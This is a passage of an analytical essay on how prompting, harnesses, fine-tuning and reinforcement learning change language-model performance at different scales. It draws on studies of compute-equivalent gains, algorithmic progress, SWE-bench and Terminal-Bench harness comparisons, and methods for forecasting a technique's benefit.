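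This argument requires that the technique truly lowers the small model's score or leaves it unchanged, and PaLM 8B's loss is small enough to be due to chance. If the true effect were a gain of half a point, changing the unit of measurement could in principle remove the interaction, but only if half a point near 5% counted for as much in the new unit as PaLM 540B's 39 points. LaMDA is stronger evidence because its losses are too large for chance to explain. With written steps, the score of its 420-million-parameter model fell from 2.6% to 0.4%, while that of its 137-billion-parameter model rose from 6.5% to 14.3%.

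LaMDA also shows how much Shapley shares can depend on the unit of measurement. In percentage points, the steps account for 2.8 of the total gain of 11.7, or about a quarter. In log-odds, the small model's loss (−1.89) outweighs the large model's gain (+0.88), so the steps have a negative share, −0.51 of a total of 1.83. The log-odds figures are rough because a score of 0.4% is only about five problems. Erdil and Besiroglu report that their own shares hold up in log-odds, so the choice of unit doesn't always matter this much.

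### Training compute as a common unit

Percentage points on one benchmark are hard to compare with points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements from many techniques into training compute. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
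2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach that second level without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes that developers use compute optimally in each case, so that C and C′ are the smallest amounts needed. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves performance on that benchmark as much as five times the training compute would. The technique may still be less useful overall, because extra compute improves a model at most tasks, while a technique such as giving it a calculator helps with only a few.

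With written reasoning steps, PaLM 62B scored 29.9%, while PaLM 540B scored 17.9% without them. Google trained both models on about the same amount of text, so the larger one took nearly nine times as much compute to train. For the 62B model, written steps therefore raised the score more than a roughly ninefold increase in training compute did.

Estimating the compute-equivalent gain requires extrapolation, because no PaLM model reached 29.9% without steps. The three unaided scores lie almost on a straight line when plotted as log-odds against the logarithm of compute. Extending that line gives a gain of roughly 0.6 at 8 billion parameters, 65 at 62 billion and 225 at 540 billion. A gain below 1 means the technique has the same effect as reducing compute, so the scale threshold is where the gain crosses 1.

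The figure for PaLM 540B is not very reliable, because extending the trend between the two larger models in percentage points instead of log-odds gives about 26,000. The third step in the definition is the weakest, especially for the most capable model in a series, because there is no larger model to compare it with.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and often gave only a lower bound, based on cases where a model with the technique beat a larger one without it. They calculated each gain at the scale used in the paper that introduced the technique. They noted that chain-of-thought prompting typically helps bigger models more, but did not try to quantify how gains vary with scale. Most of the gains they found were above five, but a ranking of techniques by these figures would partly reflect which models researchers happened to use.

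### A gain that grows with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gain from a new training method as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number. A model trained with the new method on compute C/f(C) performs as well as one trained with the old method on compute C. One test at any scale is enough to find f if it is constant, but if it varies with compute, a figure from one scale may be badly wrong at another.

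They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before it. They trained models of both kinds, none larger than about 29 million parameters, on the same web text and measured how well each predicted new text. The part of the loss that training can reduce fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers. Setting the two losses equal shows that f(C) grows as

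C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. At a fairly poor level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a better level it needed 29 times as much, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017.

Other improvements had a nearly constant effect across scales, so a single multiplier is a fair description of them. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by undoing four design changes made since 2017, and its loss fell with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one's (an exponent of −0.089 instead of −0.093). Switching between two common optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters) also made little difference to the rate.

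Techniques can also interact. When Gundlach and colleagues estimated the improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, they predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. The measured figure was 7.9. For the four design changes alone, the predicted gain was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. They attribute this to developers tuning the parts of a modern model to work together, so that putting one old part back lowers efficiency more than that part did in its original setting. The size of the shortfall depends on the method. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives gains of 5.9 and 2.7, which are still below the predictions.

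A gain that varies with compute also makes the apparent speed of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network handles each token. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two. That factor comes from earlier literature and may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies in which the design's advantage is larger and grows with compute. But the point about baselines doesn't depend on the exact number.

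Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM when they extrapolate to 2023 levels of compute. They attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text, two changes whose benefit depends on compute. The estimate required extending the fitted curves to more than 10,000 times the compute of the experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The experiments strongly support the claim that the transformer's advantage grows with compute within the range tested, but the total for 2023 is little more than a guess.

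### From training algorithms to prompts and tools

All of this concerns pretraining algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues left out reasoning models and agent software, though they say these might also depend on scale. Forethought notes that nobody has produced a clean function relating compute to the gain from improvements made after pretraining.

The reasoning about network designs applies to prompts better than the numbers do. In both cases, a single multiplier can't describe a technique whose benefit changes with scale. The choice of baseline may matter even more for prompts. A recent model does much better when it writes out steps than when it answers directly, but asking it for steps barely improves on its default behaviour.

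But there is no reason to expect smooth power laws, because the gain from a prompt can start out negative and can shrink again in very capable models. For some tools, such as the calendar that Toolformer used for questions about dates, the compute-equivalent gain may have no finite value, because a model can't learn today's date from any amount of pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this case, in which the old method levels off below the performance of the new one.

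Elicitation techniques are in one respect much easier to study than architectures, because researchers can remove a technique by changing the prompt, as they did when they tested PaLM 540B without written steps. Anyone with access to a series of models can fill in a table like the one for PaLM at modest cost. Testing an LSTM with 2023's compute would mean paying for an enormous training run of an obsolete design, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate.

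### When scale and technique improve together

Historical data usually lack models that combine new technique with old compute, or old technique with new compute. Suppose that scores rise by 10 points a year while developers use ten times as much compute each year. The added compute might account for all 10 points, or it might account for 2 and better technique for the other 8. Both explanations fit every model in the record equally well, and only a test of one of the missing combinations could show which is right.

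*Algorithmic progress in language models* tried to separate gains from scale and gains from technique using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted a formula in which each passing year has the same effect as increasing parameters and training data by a certain percentage. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A Shapley calculation attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. The paper's caveats are that the two are hard to separate because they happened together, and that some innovations may do little at small scale. Its estimates also exclude prompting and other improvements made after pretraining.

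Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that estimates of this kind could be far off. They divide the improvement per year by the improvement from more data, so a historical fit that understates the benefit of data overstates algorithmic progress. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed avoid this problem. Comparing them with the historical fit suggests that the fit overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold, which Whitfill calls a first-pass estimate.

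The error can also go the other way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, C, and related it to training compute F by

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the return to compute, and b covers everything else that makes a model better. To exclude algorithmic progress, k was estimated only from models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, in three generations of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

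Fitting k to all models at once instead raised it to 0.22 and lowered the yearly factor to 2.7. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so this fit counted some of the gains from algorithms as gains from compute. Holding the recipe fixed is the better method, but it leaves little data. Each Llama generation contributed four models, and the estimates ranged from no progress to a factor of 50 a year.

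Many of the scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, and when a model had several scores from different settings, the analysis used the highest. Better prompting and better training both raise b, so the factor of six doesn't measure the rate of progress in either one alone.

Some studies measure how much of the variation between models' scores each factor explains, which is different from its share of progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that training compute explains 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, while algorithmic progress shared across developers explains only 3–10%. Yet the same study estimates that this shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute between about 2023 and late 2024. The figures are compatible because a share of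 variation depends on which models are in the sample. If the models differ enormously in compute, compute will explain much of the variation, however much everyone's algorithms have improved. When the study looked only at large developers' models, or only at small ones, compute varied less and the share explained by algorithms rose.

### The case for one multiplier

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that better algorithms raise b and leave k unchanged, so that algorithmic progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. The paper calls this one of its most important weaknesses, since compute requirements might be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. Testing this would require leading models at very different scales, but there were too few, so the paper presents its results on the assumption that the rate of progress doesn't depend on scale.

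Other analysts make the same assumption because it simplifies their calculations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep accelerating progress without any growth in compute or staff. Its main calculation treats capability as depending only on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. A 1% improvement in algorithms then has the same effect as 1% more compute, and researchers have already measured the effect of adding compute. Without this assumption, Cunningham and colleagues would need to know how well future algorithms will work at each scale.

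With it, they calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of the Rosetta Stone scale, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% per point for recent models, and they think it is rising.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the method to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. They accept that Gundlach and colleagues have shown the simple product to be wrong. They give an extreme alternative, a formula in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available compute. If that were closer to the truth, a calculation with one multiplier would greatly overstate what better algorithms could do on their own.

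They also offer another reading of the evidence. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing and those were the algorithms worth looking for. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different ones. Something similar could be true of elicitation. Researchers in 2022 were mostly trying to get more out of the largest models, so a list of their successes would favour techniques that suit large models. When Wang and Huang built a harness for very small models, they got large gains at 0.75 billion parameters. The thresholds in the literature may therefore partly reflect which model sizes researchers focused on, though this can't explain why one fixed prompt hurts a small model and helps a large one.

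A single multiplier is more useful over a narrow range of scales than a wide one. If a gain grows as C^0.28, a figure measured at one scale is off by less than a factor of two at ten times the compute, which is tolerable given how uncertain the other inputs are. "Written steps triple the score" accurately summarizes the results for PaLM between 62 and 540 billion parameters. But the same rule predicts about 15% for PaLM 8B, which scored 4.1%, and an impossible 120% for a model that already solves 40% of the problems without written steps.

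## Whether new techniques keep improving older models

Chain-of-thought prompting appeared about two years after GPT-3 and worked on it without any change to the model. Kojima and colleagues found that it added 36 points to the largest version's score on MultiArith but did not clearly help the smaller versions. A model that is large enough for a technique to work can therefore benefit from it years after release. Smaller models benefit only after someone adapts the technique, as Ho and colleagues did when they fine-tuned the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on written solutions.

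Some techniques require a large model to create but not to use. DeepSeek used R1 to write solutions, then fine-tuned much smaller, existing Qwen models on them. Each new generation of models can therefore supply techniques that improve the previous one.

If a model's weights are frozen, the best score that any known technique gets from it can only rise or stay level, because older techniques remain available. How far the score will rise and when it will stop are uncertain.

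### Gains measured in training compute

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues made the broadest attempt to estimate these gains. They converted published results into compute-equivalent gains, the growth in training compute that would bring the same improvement. The table lists some of their results, with each technique's one-off compute as a share of the original training compute and its running compute as a multiple of the unaided model's.

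| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Web browser for answering questions (WebGPT) | Over 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Looking up similar text while writing | Over 43 on one collection of text, less on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
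| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Searching over programs and testing them (LATS) | Over 10 | None | About 80 |
| Trained verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations (Orca) | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
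| Human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Several rows describe new techniques for an existing model. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and over the next two years researchers added the verifier, the web browser and the training on human feedback. Most of the fine-tuning used less than 1% of the original training compute, so groups that could not have trained GPT-3 could still improve a model like it.

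The largest numbers in the table are the least reliable. The 3,900 is based on which answers people preferred, and InstructGPT was trained to produce answers people prefer. Minerva's 8-billion-parameter model beat PaLM 540B on the MATH problems, which supports a gain of over 67. When Davidson and colleagues instead assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, they estimated gains of 1,700 for the fine-tuning and 1.2 million for fine-tuning plus majority voting. They think some of these estimates are implausibly high.

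A technique's gain can also look large because extra compute helps little on a particular test. Google trained PaLM 540B on too little text for its size, which made scaling up look less useful than it should have, and chain of thought look better by comparison. Davidson and colleagues got much lower figures for chain of thought from a newer set of models. They also relied on results from researchers who had chosen their own benchmarks, probably ones on which their technique did well. The survey is good evidence that techniques requiring little compute often improved results as much as several times the training compute would have, but it isn't precise enough to rank them.

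LATS has a model write several versions of a program, test them and build on the most promising. In the LATS row, GPT-3.5 used this technique and scored higher on the HumanEval programming problems than its successor, GPT-4, which had only a few solved examples in its prompt. The result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 would stay ahead if both models used LATS.

### The same model in better harnesses

Software repair has the longest record of people building new harnesses for the same models. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, gives a model a real fault report and the code it refers to, then runs hidden tests on the model's repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a 300-problem subset called SWE-bench Lite with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. The gain came less than a year after the benchmark's release. Much of it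 probably reflects how little the early harness offered, since it retrieved files that seemed relevant and had GPT-4 write a repair from them without letting it explore the code.

Most of the 20-point range in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores may come from an update to the model rather than from the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software developers had checked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores run from 33.6% to 53.6% with different harnesses, and the paper attributes the range to the harness. But the lowest score belongs to the version from June 2024, while the others come, where the version is known, from an update that October. Anthropic described the update as better at reasoning and coding than its earlier models, and got 49% with a simple prompt and two tools. Without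 the June score, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, or 23 problems.

Starace cites a wider range for the same model, from 33% to 62.2%. That range may have the same flaw, since its lower end is close to the June score.

GPT-4o scores 23.2% on the same benchmark with a harness called SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless, which replaces the agent's free exploration with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. But OpenAI measured only 33.2% when it ran GPT-4o in Agentless in August 2024. A later version of Agentless or different settings could explain this 5.6-point gap, which is over a third as large as the gap between the two harnesses.

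Scores on SWE-bench Verified have also become harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated. A model that can reproduce a fix from its training data gains little from a better harness, so contamination could make harness gains look smaller in recent models.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, allows a fairer comparison between the effects of better harnesses and better models. Guo and colleagues give scores for two OpenAI models in the same two harnesses, Terminus 2 and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

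| | Terminus 2 (%) | Codex CLI (%) | Effect of harness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2 | 49.6 | +14.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0 | 62.9 | +8.9 |
| Effect of model (points) | +18.8 | +13.3 | |

Switching GPT-5 from Terminus 2 to Codex CLI raised its score by about three-quarters as much as upgrading to GPT-5.2 within Terminus 2 would have. Codex CLI gave GPT-5 its highest listed score, so no harness in the collection brought it level with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also scored higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus 2. These are leaderboard entries from different teams, who may have used different prompts and settings.

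Such differences are typical of the benchmark. Among 20 models with scores in at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. But changing the harness seldom changes which model scores higher. Starace cites a 2026 comparison of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations in which scores shifted but the ranking of the models stayed stable.

None of these comparisons set out to test old models with new techniques, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes something closer to that. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness and reran several important models, and their scores rose significantly. It also upgraded the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use, so some of the rise may come from fixing a test that had been unfair to the models rather than from new techniques.

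### Harnesses that other models write

People wrote the harnesses in those comparisons, but language models can now write them too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models build harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. The tasks came from four benchmarks about what people in a story know, believe or want. Each builder got 195 questions with answers. It wrote a harness, tested it on those questions and revised it after looking at the mistakes, usually about five times. Qian and colleagues then ran each finished harness on the full set of 3,900 questions.

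On their own, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% across the four benchmarks and the larger GPT-5.4 averaged 61.9%. With the new harnesses, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76.3% over 57 runs, and every run beat its unaided score. The best harness, which GPT-5.5 wrote, raised its score to 91.2%. Even the harnesses that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised it to 68.1%, above the unaided GPT-5.4's score.

But in the best runs the model answered few of the questions. Many questions in one benchmark, BigToM, depend on whether a character saw something change. A program that detects this can often work out the answer by rule, without calling the model. In the run that scored 91.2%, code answered 86% of the questions. In another run, with a harness by Claude Opus 4.7, code answered all of them and scored 87.9%. GPT-5.4-mini contributed nothing to that score, so the score can't be evidence of hidden ability in the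 model.

The gains on MuMA-ToM, a benchmark about several people's goals and beliefs, are better evidence about the model because code alone could answer only about 36% of the questions on average. Harnesses written by Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting raised the score from 46.9% to 87.6%.

Users who only want a task done have less reason to care whether a harness reveals a model's ability or supplies it, and for them old models may keep improving as the models that build harnesses improve. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the harness, GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 71.1% at the lowest reasoning setting to 85.6% at the highest. With the weakest builder, Grok-0.1, it reached only 56.3%. More rounds of testing did not predict a better harness, so the quality of the builder's ideas seems to have been the limit. A harness that people had designed for this kind of question scored highest,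 at 93.9%.

All of these harnesses were specific to the four benchmarks. Getting the same improvement on another task requires labelled examples of that task and a builder that can find a pattern in them.

### Does further training reveal ability or add it?

People can also keep training a released model if they have its weights. In early 2025 the s1 project turned an existing 32-billion-parameter Qwen model into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 problems with solutions from a stronger model. Such a small set can't cover much mathematics, so it most likely taught the model to reason longer using what it already knew. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* used a training set of 920 old competition problems, which supports the same explanation.

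It is harder to say what reinforcement learning does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether it lets models solve problems that they couldn't solve before. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it passes with probability

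1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that scores lower than another with one attempt per problem can score higher with many. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set, so it scores 2% with one attempt and 99% with 256. If training raises that chance to 70% on three-fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, the trained model scores 42% with one attempt but never more than 60%, however many attempts it makes.

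Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing on mathematics, programming and image-based problems, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

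Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that it answered correctly at least once. For 24 of them, at least one solution had valid reasoning. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, where an answer has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions to two competition problems, and found that they resembled solutions the base model was already likely to write.

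This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities reliable. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning on its solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned something new from its teacher. DeepSeek's training set had 800,000 samples, and the result may not hold with only a thousand.

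*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* treats a capability as elicited if the base model could already reach it, and whether it could depends on how many attempts are allowed. With 256 attempts, a model has an even chance of solving a problem if each attempt has about a 0.27% chance of success, while a single attempt would need a 50% chance. Yue and colleagues point out that with enough attempts even random text would contain a right answer, so "reachable" needs a realistic limit on attempts.

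On long tasks, it is even harder to distinguish a new ability from greater reliability. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts and has only a 22% chance of doing so within 256. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 60% of the time. This improvement can accurately be described as a new ability, as a test of whole tasks would suggest, or as only an increase in reliability, as a test of single steps would suggest.

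How useful an ability is when it shows up once in 256 attempts depends on whether anyone can recognise the right attempt. Someone with good tests for a program can run the base model many times and keep the version that passes. People who want medical or business advice usually have no such test, so the ability is useless to them until training makes it reliable.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but most of the training was short and used ordinary mathematics problems. They suggest that much longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment could take a model beyond its base. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that one such method, training with a curriculum, can extend reasoning past the base model's limits.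 The question is open, but an old model may still have room to improve either way. If Yue and colleagues are right, its base version can already solve many problems that it usually gets wrong.

### Gains that overlap

Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as techniques are combined, though they had too little data to study the question. Their reason is that multiplying the separate gains would quickly give an extremely high total. For example, three techniques that are each worth ten times the training compute would together improve an old model as much as 1,000 times the compute. Returns may diminish because different techniques fix the same mistakes. Two techniques that each fix half of a model's mistakes would together fix three-quarters if the mistakes they fix are unrelated, but only half if they fix the same ones.

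One of their examples is AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. Its developers added six techniques one at a time to a model with about a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two changes to the fine-tuning together added as much as the whole net gain. Three of the six techniques slightly lowered the score, although they might have helped if added in a different order.

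Different harnesses also solve many of the same problems. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading harnesses that all use GPT-4o on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite. The best one solved 147 problems, and at least one of the five solved 184. *ReCreate* treats the 37 extra problems as performance that the best harness leaves unused. This is an overestimate, because five attempts with a single harness would also solve more problems than one attempt, through chance alone. Scoring 184 would also require knowing which of the five repairs to submit for each problem.

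Techniques also overlap with training. Developers now train models to write out steps, call tools and check their work, so a technique that produces the same behavior has less to add. Older models lack that training and may gain more from such techniques, but fewer people are working on those models.

### Gains that shrink in stronger models

The better harness raised GPT-5's Terminal-Bench score more than GPT-5.2's. Qian and colleagues found a larger difference of this kind between two other models. The same five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by an average of 26.2 points, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score, which started at 76.1%, by only 11.0. Nearly all of Gemini's improvement came from the BigToM benchmark. The harness lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's.

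Qian and colleagues attribute this to headroom, the share of questions that a model gets wrong without help. Headroom and gain had a correlation of 0.75 in their experiments, though some of that arises because scores can't exceed 100%. Headroom doesn't explain the losses, which most likely occur because rules written to correct a model's mistakes sometimes override its right answers.

Shrinking gains imply that a harness built today will often help last year's model more than this year's, but mainly on tasks for which the older model already has the necessary skills. On the open-ended tasks that Hu and colleagues tested, the richer harness mainly helped the newest models, and Starace found the largest gap between harnesses in the strongest Claude model.

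Small changes can still help recent models. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested a general agent on interactive puzzles, mazes and command-line tasks. He changed one instruction to encourage the agent to report difficulties and hand back control. When it did, a program told it to continue. Average scores rose on the puzzles and mazes but hardly changed on the command-line tasks.

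Rodionov's general agent also had a rule for when to restart a puzzle, but the model did not apply it consistently. When he had a short script apply the rule instead, the agent closed part of the gap with an agent specialised for the puzzles. The general agent did worse than the specialised one even with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a stronger model had not made the specialised procedures unnecessary.

### How much remains untapped

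A model's abilities that nobody has yet drawn out are sometimes called an overhang. The argument that the overhang is large starts with GPT-3. When it came out, nobody knew that it could solve word problems by writing out steps, and researchers took years to find out what else it could do. Companies now replace their models so quickly that they have little time to study any of them. On this view, our inability to name the next big technique is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because nobody could have named the last few in advance either.

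The argument against a large overhang is that developers now do much of the searching themselves through reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, including ways of reasoning and using tools that no prompt writer has thought of. After a lot of this training, a model should be using most of its easily reached ability on tasks with checkable answers, at least when given the amount of computation it had in training. People who look for more usually find that the model's errors come from shallow understanding, which no harness can fix. Waiting six months for a better model has often improved results more than working on the old one.

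The results of Yue and colleagues complicate this second argument. By their estimate, the six algorithms left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's score on one attempt and the base model's on 256. Closing the gap would mean solving on the first try everything the base model can solve in 256, so it is an upper limit on further gains, not a forecast. Reasoning models are also a reason for caution, because until late 2024 few people outside the laboratories knew how much existing base models could improve with further training.

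Older models might also improve if they use more computation when running. Davidson and colleagues estimate that having AlphaCode write 1,000 times as many candidate programs improved its performance as much as using over 100 times the training compute would. But the extra computation adds to the cost of every problem, and recent reasoning models already use a lot of computation by default.

A fair test would give today's best techniques to the leading models of six, 12 and 18 months ago and compare them with today's models. Existing results come close to this only for coding. Better techniques have sometimes lifted a coding model past an unaided successor, as LATS did for GPT-3.5. But GPT-5 in its best listed harness still trailed GPT-5.2 in a worse one. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because some models get more tuning than others. Starace notes that METR, which measures the length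 of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the others.

The largest overhang is probably in messy work without checkable answers, such as running a small business or using ordinary office software, where developers have had less to train on and have built fewer good harnesses. One way to bound it is to assume that, with better technique, a model could do such work as well as it now does comparable checkable tasks. This requires finding tasks that really are comparable. When an agent loses track of a customer's order, it may need a better harness or the model may not be capable enough, and the failure looks the same in both cases.

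## Predicting a technique's benefit and allowing for it in safety tests

Testing a new technique on a small model takes less compute, but the result may not carry over to a large one. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1, the smallest model did worse with instructions it wrote for itself and much better with instructions from GPT-4o. On the largest model, self-written and GPT-4o instructions had almost the same effect.

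Testing a second size doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Suppose someone had taken PaLM's GSM8K scores at 8 and 62 billion parameters, with and without worked steps, converted them to log-odds, and extrapolated each pair linearly in the logarithm of model size. At 540 billion parameters, this would have given 18.6% for direct answers, close to the actual 17.9%, but 83% with worked steps, far above the actual 56.9%. The predicted benefit would have been 64 points, compared with an actual benefit of 39. A trial on the 8-billion-parameter model alone would have suggested a slight loss. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gain from self-filtering rises with the logarithm of compute, and extrapolating that trend is risky for the same reason.

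### Pooling many model families

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got more data points by combining 77 public base models from 21 families. Training compute is a poor common scale for such a mixture, because some families get much more out of it than others. They therefore built a scale from benchmark scores:

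1. They collected every model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and so on.
2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.
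3. They checked that these capability factors rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute within each family.
4. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy on a new task from a model's three factors.
5. They fitted this curve separately to scores with and without a technique. The distance between the two curves is the predicted benefit.

The curve in step 4 is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(β·S + α))

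where S is the list of a model's three factors, and β and α are numbers chosen to fit the data. Within one family, two such curves with different slopes cross exactly once, and the crossing is the scale threshold. If the curve with the technique is the steeper one, the predicted benefit is negative below the threshold, grows above it, and shrinks again as both curves approach 100%. The method can therefore represent a benefit that rises and falls, which a straight line can't.

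Ruan and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting and with a vote over five chains. They fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. They left GSM8K out of the tests in step 1 to avoid using GSM8K scores to predict themselves. The curves accurately predicted the stronger models' scores with and without the techniques, more reliably than curves based on parameter count or training compute. The benefit of chain of thought grew much more steeply with capability than the benefit of voting.

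They measured forecast error as mean squared error, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.0025 corresponds to a typical miss of 5 percentage points. The error in a predicted benefit can be larger, because the benefit is the difference between two predictions. If each prediction misses by about 5 points independently, their difference misses by about 7. An error of that size would matter little for a gain like PaLM 540B's 39 points, but it would hide a gain of 4 or 5.

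Ruan and colleagues also published fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up on four tasks that earlier research had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. This later test is better evidence than the original split into weak and strong models, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that didn't exist yet.

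The method also gives some idea of which models will benefit at a lower capability than others. Microsoft's Phi models, which learned partly from text written by other models, began to gain from chain of thought at a lower capability than other families, but their gains then rose more slowly. DeepSeek's coding models showed a milder version of the same pattern. A researcher with a new prompt doesn't need to run all 47 models, because Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen ones reproduced the main trends.

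The "weak" models in this test were trained with less compute, but they were not always less capable. When Ruan and colleagues tried the same cutoff on simple arithmetic, so many of the small models were already near perfect that they had to lower it to a quarter. Some of the models used to fit the chain-of-thought curve had probably started to benefit too, in which case the forecast extends a rise that had already begun. The method also covers only simple prompting and basic agents, not fine-tuning or techniques that use a lot of extra computation.

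### Forecasting before any model succeeds

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case in which every available model still scores no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in even weaker ones.

They describe the jump with a bent line. If L is a model's pretraining loss, which falls as training continues, then

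accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

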